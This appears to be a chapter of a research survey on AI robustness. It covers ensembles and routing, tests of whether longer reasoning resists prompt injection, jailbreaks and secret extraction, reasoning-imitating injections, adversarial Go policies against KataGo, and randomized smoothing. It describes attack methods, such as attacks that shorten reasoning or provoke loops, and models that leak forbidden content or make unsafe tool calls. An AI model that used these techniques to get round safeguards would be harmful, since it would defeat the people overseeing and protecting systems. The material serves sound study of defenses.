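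Donghwan Kim made the second comparison for every possible trio in three pools of 20 to 30 models. The vote beat the best member in 9.95% of trios on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, in 4.68% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and in 0.61% on MuSiQue, which requires models to combine facts from several documents. In every trio, at least one weaker model correctly answered some question that the best one missed. But the two weaker models outvoted the best model when it was correct about three to four times as often as they corrected its mistakes.

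Chen found a similar loss in trios drawn from 15 models. The trios' votes scored an average of ten points below their best member on MMLU-Pro and two points below it on an easier mix of tests. But when the members had similar accuracy, three different models beat three samples from the best model by an average of 2.7 points on MMLU-Pro, with a gain in all 60 splits of the data. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more strongly correlated, the gain was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

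Other studies that report gains also chose or weighted their models carefully. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) found that equal weights worked when the models were close in accuracy and made different mistakes. Combining two models with a wide gap in accuracy helped only when one model had between a twelfth and a sixth of the weight. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026), selecting complementary models raised the score from 0.380 for the best model to 0.498 on one task, and from 0.786 to 0.812 on another. Turkmen and colleagues did better by adding the model that contributed the most new information than by taking the most accurate ones.

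Diversity scores can mislead an engineer who ignores accuracy. One score that Donghwan Kim examined measures how often at least one of two models is wrong, so it rises when either model gets worse. Its correlation with the average error rate of an ensemble's members was at least 0.97 in all three pools, which means that choosing the ensemble with the highest score would mostly mean choosing weak models.

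A model's family also does not reliably predict what it will add to a pool. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight ways of choosing models for difficult science questions. Larger pools often did worse than the best single model, and the greatest improvement over a single model came from choosing within one family. Models from different families may share fewer errors, but that helps only if the added models are accurate enough.

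The gain also has to justify the cost. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a vote of 12 models scored 88.0% on medical questions and cost 10.2 times as much as the best single model, which scored 88.3%. The best possible committee, chosen with hindsight, had four models and scored 89.4% at 3.1 times the cost of the best model.

A router avoids running every model, but it has to choose the right one for each question. On Chen's easier mix of tests, perfect routing would have added 4.4 points to the best model's accuracy. A trained router achieved about 9% of that gain, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. When GPT-5-mini acted as the router and was given a summary of each model's strengths, it sent every question to the model that was best overall.

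A cascade was more useful for saving money. GPT-5-nano answered each question five times, and the system passed the question to Claude Opus 4.8 when those answers disagreed too much. At the same budget, this was 11.4 points more accurate than sending questions to Opus at random. The cascade saved money at accuracy levels up to that of Opus alone.

All comparisons with the best model assume that someone can identify that model. Donghwan Kim tested this by choosing the best model in each trio on half of the questions and comparing it with the vote on the other half. The share of trios in which the vote won rose to 16% on MMLU-Pro, 13% on TruthfulQA and 3% on MuSiQue. Both halves came from the same benchmark, so the model that did best on one half usually did well on the other. After a distribution shift, the ranking could change more, which would make relying on the previous best model riskier.

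## Longer reasoning against adversarial prompts

A system can also spend extra computation on a single, longer chain of reasoning instead of on more models or samples. Many reasoning models have an effort setting that controls how much reasoning they write before answering. In ordinary use, models correct few of their own mistakes when they check their work after a first answer. Checking could help more under attack, because the attacker's text often conflicts with a rule elsewhere in the prompt, and longer reasoning gives the model more chance to detect the conflict.

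### OpenAI's tests on o1

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They varied how much the models reasoned and measured how often attacks succeeded. They did not train the models to resist these attacks, and in the text experiments they did not tell the models what to expect.

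Most of the tests had an unambiguous rule. In one group, the model had to solve a math problem and ignore a marked block of text. The attacker controlled that block and wanted a particular wrong answer: 42, the right answer plus one, or the right answer times seven. Another test used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads while doing a task. The model had to answer a question from a web page, and the hidden instructions told it to output a certain word instead. In both cases it is easy to check whether the attack worked.

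Some attacks filled the attacker's block with misleading examples. Others were written by a second language model, which had up to 25 tries and received feedback on how earlier attempts had failed. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacks' success rate usually fell toward zero as the target models reasoned for longer, though stronger attacks took more reasoning to resist.

The researchers also gave the attacker direct access to the model's internal representation of the text, which ordinary users don't have. Longer reasoning still helped on nearly every task, but an attacker with no limits on this access soon succeeded almost every time.

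More reasoning did not always help. When the attacker wanted the model to output seven times the right answer, the attack failed at the lowest levels of reasoning, probably because the model couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions either. As reasoning increased, the attack's success rate rose at first, then fell toward zero.

### Ambiguous requests

The results were different for misuse requests, which ask for information that a safety policy may forbid. The attacking model could reword each request freely, and it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.

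Zaremba and colleagues attribute the attacks' success more to ambiguous rules than to the model. Much of the requested information has both harmless and harmful uses, so answering a prompt reworded to remove the harmful intent might not break OpenAI's policy. The automatic grader still counted such answers as successful attacks, and human reviewers often disagreed about them. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether longer reasoning helps a model resist attacks, because there was no agreed correct response.

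Another test used similar requests with a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to break its safety rules. The models did better with more reasoning, even when the score counted only the worst tenth of their responses. So the attacker's ability to keep rewording a request mattered as well as ambiguity, because it exposed gaps in the policy that the fixed set did not.

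### Human attackers

Forty people then attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They tried to get forbidden content in four categories, including extremism and self-harm, and continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. The researchers then tested each successful prompt at the other four levels.

| | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
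|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Finding a successful attack took roughly twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. The averages are imprecise because each level had only 20 successes. If every attempt at a level had the same chance of success, the standard error would be about 2 attempts at the lowest level and 5 at the highest. The difference between those two levels is then probably real, but the three levels in between are indistinguishable. Prompts reused from other levels became less effective up to the third level, and their effectiveness hardly changed after that.

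The attackers reached their quota at every level. For someone willing to make a few dozen attempts, the highest setting was a delay.

### The conditions for a benefit

Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions that a model has to meet to respond safely under attack:

1. It can separate its prompt into parts, so that it can tell instructions from data and important instructions from less important ones.
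2. A specification exists that says what is allowed and how to resolve conflicts.
3. The model knows that specification.
4. It can apply the specification to particular cases, including cases unlike its training data.

Their results concern only the fourth condition. They compare the model to a judge, who may apply a clear law better with more time but can't repair a law full of loopholes.

The model also has to use the extra time, and an attacker may be able to prevent that. One kind of attack in the study got the models to reason less than usual, which made other attacks more effective. This attack worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. A monitoring system could look for it, since unusually short reasoning is easy to detect.

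At every effort setting except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of responses with the longest reasoning than in responses of median length. Zaremba and colleagues think the model was stuck in unproductive loops in those longest responses, and they warn that an attacker could cause such loops deliberately. The MAKER system discarded very long responses for a similar reason. A higher effort setting can therefore make attacks less successful on average even though the longest responses are among the least safe.

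### Open models and exposed reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the comparison on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of reasoning with token budgets ranging from 100 to 16,000. When a model reached its budget, they made it answer immediately, and when it stopped early, they prompted it to continue.

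In the prompt injection test, the prompt told the model to ignore any instructions in a block of data. QwQ-32B ignored them about 35% of the time with the smallest reasoning budget and 75% with the largest. In a second test, attackers tried to extract a secret from the model's instructions, and QwQ-32B went from protecting it about 60% of the time to 80%. Refusal of harmful requests barely changed with reasoning length. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% at every budget. As in OpenAI's results, there were gains where the prompt states a clear rule and little change where the model has to judge what counts as harmful.

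These figures cover only the final answer. Wu and colleagues then examined the reasoning, which some developers show to users, and counted a failure if the harmful or forbidden content appeared anywhere in it. By this measure, longer reasoning made the models less robust. R1-Qwen-14B's robustness in the injection test fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning budget grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

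The reason is partly arithmetic. If each token has at least a probability p of revealing something it shouldn't, whatever came before, the probability of at least one such token in L tokens is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

When p is 0.01%, that probability is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Real risks vary from token to token, but extending a chain still can't remove what the model has already written. A later step can correct the final answer, but a reader may already have seen the earlier text.

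How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Wu and colleagues point out that someone who injects instructions usually cares about the final output, so R1-Qwen-14B's steep fall in robustness may do little practical harm. But an attacker trying to extract a secret succeeds if it appears anywhere, even outside the final output, and in that test the same model's robustness fell by roughly 60%.

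Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem. In a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Some models also use tools while they reason, and an unsafe action can take effect before the model reaches its answer. Wu and colleagues simulated this by letting models write tool calls in their reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls every time with 100 reasoning tokens, but only about 87% of the time with 8,000. The 100-token limit leaves little room for any tool call, which may partly explain the perfect score.

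### Extra compute and initial robustness

Longer reasoning helped much less when the attack was in an image. OpenAI tested a version of o1 that accepts images on Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs with small changes designed to make models misidentify them. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacks' success rate fell from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown.

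McDonald and colleagues propose the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), which holds that extra computation helps more when the model's training data better reflects the components of the attacked input. For example, a model can't apply a rule to an image it has badly misread. Training on attacked examples, called adversarial training, should therefore make later reasoning more useful.

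They tested this on three related models that accept images and text: LLaVA-v1.5, with no adversarial training, FARE-LLaVA, with a little, and Delta2-LLaVA, with a lot. The attacker had full access to each model and adjusted the image's pixels in small steps until the model gave a chosen wrong description. The researchers counted the steps, up to a limit of 100. The defense was an instruction to trust a written description over the image if the two conflicted, along with the correct description, repeated up to five times. The table gives averages over 12 combinations of image and question.

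| Model | Small pixel changes, no defense | Small pixel changes, five repeats | Large pixel changes, no defense | Large pixel changes, five repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 5.7 steps | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 18.8 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | No success | No success | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The defense more than doubled the number of steps needed against Delta2-LLaVA but added only one or two against LLaVA-v1.5. FARE-LLaVA gained more when the pixel changes were small, as the hypothesis predicts, although that gain is only slightly larger than the standard error of either average.

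This experiment tests the hypothesis only indirectly, because the extra computation went into reading a longer prompt rather than reasoning, and that prompt contained the correct description. The result shows that the better-trained model was more able to follow reliable text when the image was misleading.

In a second experiment, on Attack-Bard, written reasoning raised accuracy on the attacked images from 38% to 44.5% for LLaVA-v1.5, from 56% to 65.5% for FARE-LLaVA and from 62% to 73% for Delta2-LLaVA. Only the last two gains met the researchers' standard for statistical significance, but with 200 images, the differences among the three gains are too small to prove much. The comparison with clean images is more informative. LLaVA-v1.5 gained 12.5 points from reasoning on clean images, about twice its gain on attacked images, while the other two models gained about as much on both. Larger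 models without adversarial training did not make up for its absence through size, as Llama-3.2-Vision-90B gained half a point on attacked images and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B gained five, neither a significant gain.

McDonald and colleagues also tested InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason at length. Thousands of extra reasoning tokens helped it significantly only after its image-processing part had some adversarial training. When they varied that training, the versions that did best on attacked images with almost no reasoning gained less from additional reasoning. They suggest that the training had already provided most of the available improvement. Some initial robustness may therefore be necessary, but more of it does not always increase the benefit of reasoning. In the version of *Get RICH or Die Scaling* for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, they recommend combining adversarial training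 with longer reasoning.

### How a change in the input carries through a chain

Another ICLR paper treats the problem mathematically. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, model reasoning as a repeated calculation in which each step uses the result of the previous step and also reads the original input again. Suppose that two versions of a prompt differ by an amount δ, and that the model's internal states differ by εₖ after step k. If the model responds smoothly to changes, then

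‖εₖ‖ ≤ γ‖εₖ₋₁‖ + C‖δ‖

The double bars mean the size of a difference. The constant γ limits how much of the previous step's difference carries over, and C limits how strongly a step responds to the difference in the input. If γ is less than 1, the upper bound approaches C‖δ‖ / (1 − γ) as the number of steps grows. This limit is above zero because every step reads the changed input again.

With γ at 0.5 and C at 0.2, the limit is 0.4 times the size of the input change. If a disturbance to the model's state makes the difference start at 1.0 times that size, the bound falls to 0.7 after one step and 0.55 after two, and approaches 0.4. The effect of the initial disturbance fades, but the effect of the changed input may persist. Similarly, when von Recum and colleagues damaged models' reasoning but left the question intact, the models usually recovered.

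Wang and colleagues' definitions don't support their conclusion that more steps always lower the bound. They start both versions from the same blank state, so the difference after the first step is at most 0.2 in this example. The bound then rises to 0.3 and 0.35 as it approaches 0.4. They also conclude that even infinite reasoning can't remove the effect, but an upper bound above zero doesn't prove that the actual effect stays above zero.

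Their experiments are better support for both claims. They gave four open models many versions of the prompt for each question and measured how much the answers varied. The variation fell as the models used more reasoning steps, then levelled off within the 16 steps tested. But these versions came from methods for improving prompts and weren't chosen to cause failures, whereas an attacker would look for the changes with the largest effect.

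### Reasoning effort in 2026 models

Newer models resist injected instructions much better than o1 did, but the few tests that vary their reasoning effort show that more effort helps only a little.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Climbing the Hill* (2026), in which Yin, Jin and colleagues trained a small language model to write prompt injections and tested it on 560 cases where an agent shops, manages code or handles everyday tasks. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, a single attempt succeeded 19.4% of the time at low reasoning effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high. At least one of ten attempts succeeded in 48.4% of cases at low effort and 43.6% at high. In the cases involving code, single attempts succeeded slightly more often at high effort than at low.

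In *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an online summary of Anthropic's test results, more reasoning slightly helped one of two Claude models controlling a computer and made almost no difference to the other. *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (2026) reports a much smaller test of Sarvam-105B with reasoning on and off. Fewer attacks succeeded with reasoning on, but the result is inconclusive because the effect went in opposite directions in the study's two phases.

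| Model and test | Attack success, less reasoning | Attack success, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra, one attempt | 19.4% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra, ten attempts | 48.4% | 43.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, computer use | 14.4% | 12.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, computer use | 0.39% | 0.43% |
| Sarvam-105B | 7 of 24 | 4 of 23 |

The contrast with o1 probably comes more from the tasks than the models. OpenAI's mathematics prompts marked exactly which text to ignore. An agent usually has to work out which parts of a web page or a tool's output to trust. This is the first of the four conditions, and Zaremba and colleagues did not claim that longer reasoning would satisfy it.

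The choice of model affected the attack's success rate far more than the effort setting did. At medium effort, a single attempt by the same attacker succeeded 69.6% of the time against GPT-5.6-Luna, 18.3% against Terra and 2.9% against Sol. The attacker had trained against Luna and Terra but not Sol, so the Sol figure might rise with further attacker training. Yin and colleagues also tested the newer GPT-6-Luna, against which ten attempts succeeded in 47.3% of cases, but they did not vary its effort.

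Other tests show large differences between models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the attack success rate after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. But a newer model isn't always safer. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test of injections against agents, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano. Protection outside the model can also have a larger effect than reasoning effort. According to the news site VentureBeat, an adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment with reasoning on, and added safeguards cut that to 2.09%.

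### Whether longer reasoning is redundancy

A longer chain of reasoning has more steps, but the model generates each one from the same prompt, including whatever the attacker put there, and from everything it has written so far. Adding more steps is a weak defense if the steps fail together.

The human test allows a rough estimate of how much an independent check would help. Attackers needed an average of about 11 attempts per success at o1-preview's lowest setting and 22.6 at its highest. If they had also had to defeat a second, fully independent check as strong as the lowest setting, they would have needed about 121.

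McDonald and colleagues tested reasoning that depended entirely on a corrupted input. They had models describe attacked photographs and gave only the descriptions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had to name the main object. LLaVA-v1.5 described one photograph of a water bird as an abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" whether it reasoned briefly or at length. Across the whole set, more reasoning did not improve Claude's accuracy with LLaVA-v1.5's descriptions, because they often lacked the information it needed.

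Attackers can also target the chain of reasoning itself. In tests described in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), attacker text written in the style of reasoning scored as more typical of a model's reasoning than its actual reasoning did, as measured from the model's internal activity. The attack failed when the researchers removed the style. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) reports success rates of up to 50% for injections that imitate a model's reasoning, while similar ordinary injections never worked. If a model can't distinguish its own earlier steps from inserted ones, a later step can hardly act as an independent check on an earlier one.

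Longer reasoning is better understood as improving a single component than as adding redundancy. When a prompt contains both an attack and a clear rule against following it, a model that reasons for longer often applies the rule more reliably. The results for o1 and QwQ-32B show that this can help a great deal, but the system still has only one chain of reasoning. Search, which also uses extra computation, at least compares alternatives before choosing one.

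Wu and colleagues did not test whether the same computation would improve robustness more if it were split among several separate chains, with a majority vote on the answer. Separate chains would not inherit each other's mistakes, but they would all receive the same prompt. An attack that succeeds on 20% of chains would win a majority vote among three chains about 10% of the time, while one that succeeds on 60% would win about 65% of the time. An attacker who can test prompts in advance would look for one that succeeds on most chains.

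## Search in Go programs against adversarial opponents

Go programs allow a clean test of how much search adds to robustness, because a program can choose a move from a single forward pass of its neural network or use the same network to search millions of positions first.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 points. A group of connected stones stays on the board as long as it touches an empty point. When the opponent fills the last of these points, they remove the whole group. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

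### How KataGo searches

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself. KataGo's network takes a position and produces a policy, which gives each legal move a probability of being a good choice, and a value, which estimates the chance of winning. Without search, KataGo chooses its moves from the policy alone.

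With search, KataGo builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time:

1. It starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree, choosing the move with the highest score at each point.
2. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds that position and runs the network on it.
3. It updates the average value of every position it passed through.

The score of a move is

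V + 1.1 × P × √N / (1 + n)

V is the average value of the positions searched so far after that move, from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. P is the policy's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of times the search has tried any move from that position. The first term favours moves that have worked well so far, and the second favours moves that the policy recommends but the search has rarely tried.

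Each trip down the tree is one visit, so a search of 4,096 visits examines roughly 4,096 positions. KataGo then usually plays the move with the most visits.

### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. They estimated that the version they attacked played like a weak professional without search and, with more than about 128 search visits, better than any human. Their adversary played only legal moves, but it could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies. It learned from games against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weak ones.

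The first adversary exploited a rule that ends the game when both players pass. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, by reaching positions where KataGo passed too early. The adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo searched with 8 visits, and it could no longer win at 32.

Wang and colleagues then blocked early passes and trained a second adversary, which found a much more durable weakness. This adversary first places a small group that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then slowly encircles the ring and captures it, which decides the game.

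For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. In one game that a Go expert analysed, for more than 100 moves after the encirclement began, KataGo could still have saved the ring. Someone who had played for a few months might have found the moves needed. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that such programs struggle to judge groups that loop round and connect to themselves, which are very rare in normal games.

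The adversary is a poor Go player. It lost to a novice on the research team and ranked as a beginner after more than 2,300 games on a public server. It therefore beats KataGo by exploiting a particular error rather than through general skill. Training it took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

### Win rates as search grows

The table shows how the ring attack did against KataGo without the block on early passes. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

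| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Search helped, but it took a great deal of computation. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, and the adversary still won most games. With only 50 games at each of the two highest settings, the difference between 82% and 72% could be chance. KataGo also had to split its largest search across 1,024 parallel threads, which somewhat weakens its play for a given number of visits.

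A better adversary could probably have won more often. At one million visits, the adversary lost nine games, but in five of them it had reached a winning position before making a mistake. It had been predicting KataGo's replies from the policy alone. When the researchers let it also simulate some of KataGo's search, it found a correct move in all five positions.

### Why search helps and where it stops

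Search helps because it can play out the capture. Once the ring is off the board, the network no longer has to judge whether the ring is safe. The search also looks for the opponent's best replies, so when it finds the capture, it visits that line more often, which lowers the branch's average value. By contrast, a majority vote would override a single sample that identified the danger.

Until the search reaches the capture, however, every position it examines still contains the ring, and the same network evaluates them all. If the network puts KataGo's chance of winning at 99% in each of these positions, the average is 99% however many the search examines. Averaging removes only errors that vary between positions, and this error is the same in all of them. The same happened in Checkers Jumping, where extra votes confirmed a model's consistent copying mistakes.

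The amount of search needed to reach the capture grows quickly with the number of moves leading to it. Wu points out that when all moves have the same value, visits spread roughly in proportion to the policy's probabilities. A network that evaluates the ring as safe whatever is played gives all moves nearly the same value. If the policy gives each move in the capturing sequence a probability of 20%, the search follows a three-move sequence to the end about once in 125 visits (0.2³ = 1/125).

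| Moves until the capture | Visits for each time the search reaches it |
|---|---|
| 3 | 125 |
| 6 | 16,000 |
| 8 | 390,000 |
| 10 | 9.8 million |
| 13 | 1.2 billion |

In this example, an attacker who makes the trap two moves longer forces KataGo to search 25 times as much. The real probabilities vary from move to move, but the adversary learned to set longer traps. Wang and colleagues examined 25 games from each of two settings and counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to save the game to the capture. The average was 6.4 moves for an early version of the adversary, trained against KataGo at no more than 256 visits. It was 8.4 moves for the final version, trained against up to 131,072 visits, in its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits.

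To test how much search KataGo needed to find the right move, they also took ten decisive positions from games it had lost to the early adversary at about 1,600 visits. KataGo ranked a winning move first in two of them with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000, and in eight with 500,000. They then took five positions that KataGo had lost at one million visits. Even with a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five.

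### Three attempts to defend Go programs

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three ways to remove the weakness. They tested each defended program with adaptive attacks, training new adversaries against it.

The first defense was to train on examples of the attack. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with vulnerable rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries that beat the December 2023 version. One used a different kind of ring. The other used an unrelated "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing.

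The developer added examples of both attacks to the training games. By May 2024, the new ring attack's success rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift attack's had fallen from 91% to 0% at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which made larger, oblong rings. It won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

The second defense repeated this contest automatically for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary, and a new adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. With at least 16 visits, each version usually beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. The last adversary, which KataGo had not trained against, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, which limited how many rounds the researchers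 could run.

The third defense changed the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its evaluation from small neighbourhoods of the board, so perhaps it had learned a local test of safety that failed on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program played at about the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits. Without retraining, the original adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After retraining, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits.

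The table gives the adversaries' win rates, with a dash where the paper's main results give no figure.

| Defended program | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger rings | – | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last adversary in the series | – | 59% | 42% |
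| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 81% | 4% | – |
| Vision transformer | Retrained original | – | – | 78% |

The defenses made attacks harder. The first ring attack had won 72% of games against the original KataGo, even when KataGo used 10 million visits. The adversaries that beat the retrained versions of KataGo won less often, though training each of them took at most 26% of the computation used to train its target. The transformer result is weaker evidence about how much computation an attack needs, because the adversary used more than four times as much as the transformer.

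More search works well against the gift attack because the damage follows within a small, fixed number of moves. An attacker can delay the capture of a ring much longer. This difference doesn't explain every result, since the separately trained ring attack also nearly stopped working at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect this attack's training started from a poor point or stopped too early, but could not tell which.

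They also found that each defended program needed more extra search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat a copy of itself in ordinary play. Yet an amateur could easily defend against these adversaries' strategies.

### Other Go programs and human players

Two other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Wang and colleagues ran their adversary against both without retraining it, at settings where the programs probably play better than any human. It won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs.

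People can use the strategy more flexibly than the adversary. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of both studies, learned it from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then on a public Go server, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each, and later beat the vision transformer at 65,536 visits. Other players have used ring attacks against several more programs, including Tencent's FineArt.

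These programs come from different developers, but most learn by playing themselves. Tseng and colleagues ruled out convolutional networks as the cause and consider self-play a likely explanation. A program that plays only copies of itself may rarely meet a ring that an opponent is trying to capture. A panel of Go programs might therefore share the error, as Knight and Leveson's independently written programs shared theirs. But the low win rates without retraining suggest that a panel would stop many attacks designed for one member. An attacker who trained against the whole panel might do better, but neither study tested this.

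In 2026, after these experiments, KataGo gained a transformer-based network. According to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, the new network analyses games better and misreads fewer complicated fights. This is only weak evidence that it resists ring attacks, given how the earlier transformer fared. Tseng and colleagues also mention another team's hybrid of a transformer and a convolutional network, which handled ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but remained vulnerable.

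A Go program's strength in ordinary play can differ greatly from its robustness to attacks. In 2026, Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, beat KataGo 2–1, but he received a two-stone handicap and extra time to make the match roughly even (Go Magic, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, 2026). Pelrine had earlier used the ring attack to beat a KataGo-based program while giving it a nine-stone handicap.

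### How far the results apply to language models

Robustness should be easy to achieve in Go, because the attacker can only make legal moves, the winner is always clear, and the programs are far better than any human in normal games. The failure of three reasonable defenses is therefore good evidence that high average performance doesn't make a system robust. However, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. If KataGo has this weakness because it learned by playing against itself, language models may not have a close equivalent, since they learn first from text by many different people.

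The win rates cannot be used to estimate how often an attack on a language model would succeed. The original ring adversary needed about a million training games and unrestricted access to KataGo's network, while someone attacking a commercial chatbot may have only a limited number of attempts and see only its answers.

The reason search stops helping should also apply outside Go, to any system that explores many lines of reasoning and scores them all with one model, because an error in the scoring affects every line.

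Go programs also have an advantage over many language-model systems because a search that goes deep enough reaches the capture, where the rules determine the result. Search can expose some of a language model's errors in the same way when the model can run tests on its software or use a proof checker on its formal proofs. But when a model must judge whether a reworded request is harmful, looking further ahead may never produce a result that corrects its judgment.

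## Voting over altered copies of an input

A system that classifies images or answers prompts can alter an input before the model receives it, whereas a Go program has to play from the position its opponent has created. If the system runs the model on randomly altered copies of the input and takes a vote, it can stop an attack that works only on the exact input. All the votes come from one model, so voting helps only against attacks that the alterations disrupt.

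### Randomized smoothing

Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give it the wrong label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how a vote over noisy copies can provably resist such changes. The method has four steps:

1. Add random noise to every pixel value. The noise follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation σ, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.
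2. Classify many noisy copies and count the labels.
3. Return the most frequent label, or abstain if its lead could be due to chance.
4. Use the counts to calculate a radius within which no change to the image can alter the result.

If a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, the radius is

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the method uses a lower bound estimated from the vote totals. It also counts all the other copies as votes for the runner-up, which simplifies the formula to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). With noise of 0.5 and a lower bound of 90%, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

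The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. A change of size 0.64 could alter one value by 163 of the 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 values by about 5 levels each.

The formula comes from treating the noisy copies as a cloud centred on the image, which moves as a whole when an attacker changes the image. The worst case for the defender is a classifier with a straight boundary directly across the cloud's path. If 90% of the cloud is on the winning side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, and moving the cloud that far splits the vote evenly. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other classifier with the same 90% would lose votes faster. In the example, the winning label keeps at least 75% of the copies after a change of size 0.3, and at least 61% after a change of size 0.5.

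One network classifies every copy, and the theorem holds whatever flaws that network has, so the vote doesn't need different models that make different mistakes. The system draws fresh noise for each copy after the attacker has chosen the image, and the theorem limits how many votes the attacker's change can shift.

In practice, the network has to train on noisy images, or it will classify the copies badly. The table shows the results on ImageNet. An image counts as certified if the system labels it correctly and its radius is at least the one shown.

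| Noise (σ) | Accuracy without an attack | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

More noise makes larger radii possible but lowers ordinary accuracy. Certification is also slow. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds on ImageNet. At their confidence level of 99.9%, even a unanimous vote could certify a radius of at most 1.5σ with 100 copies and 3.8σ with 100,000. Answering without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, though the system abstained on 12% of images.

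### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate covers only changes smaller than the radius. Rotating a photograph slightly can change thousands of pixel values by large amounts, so the rotated copy may fall far outside the radius even though a person would hardly notice the difference.

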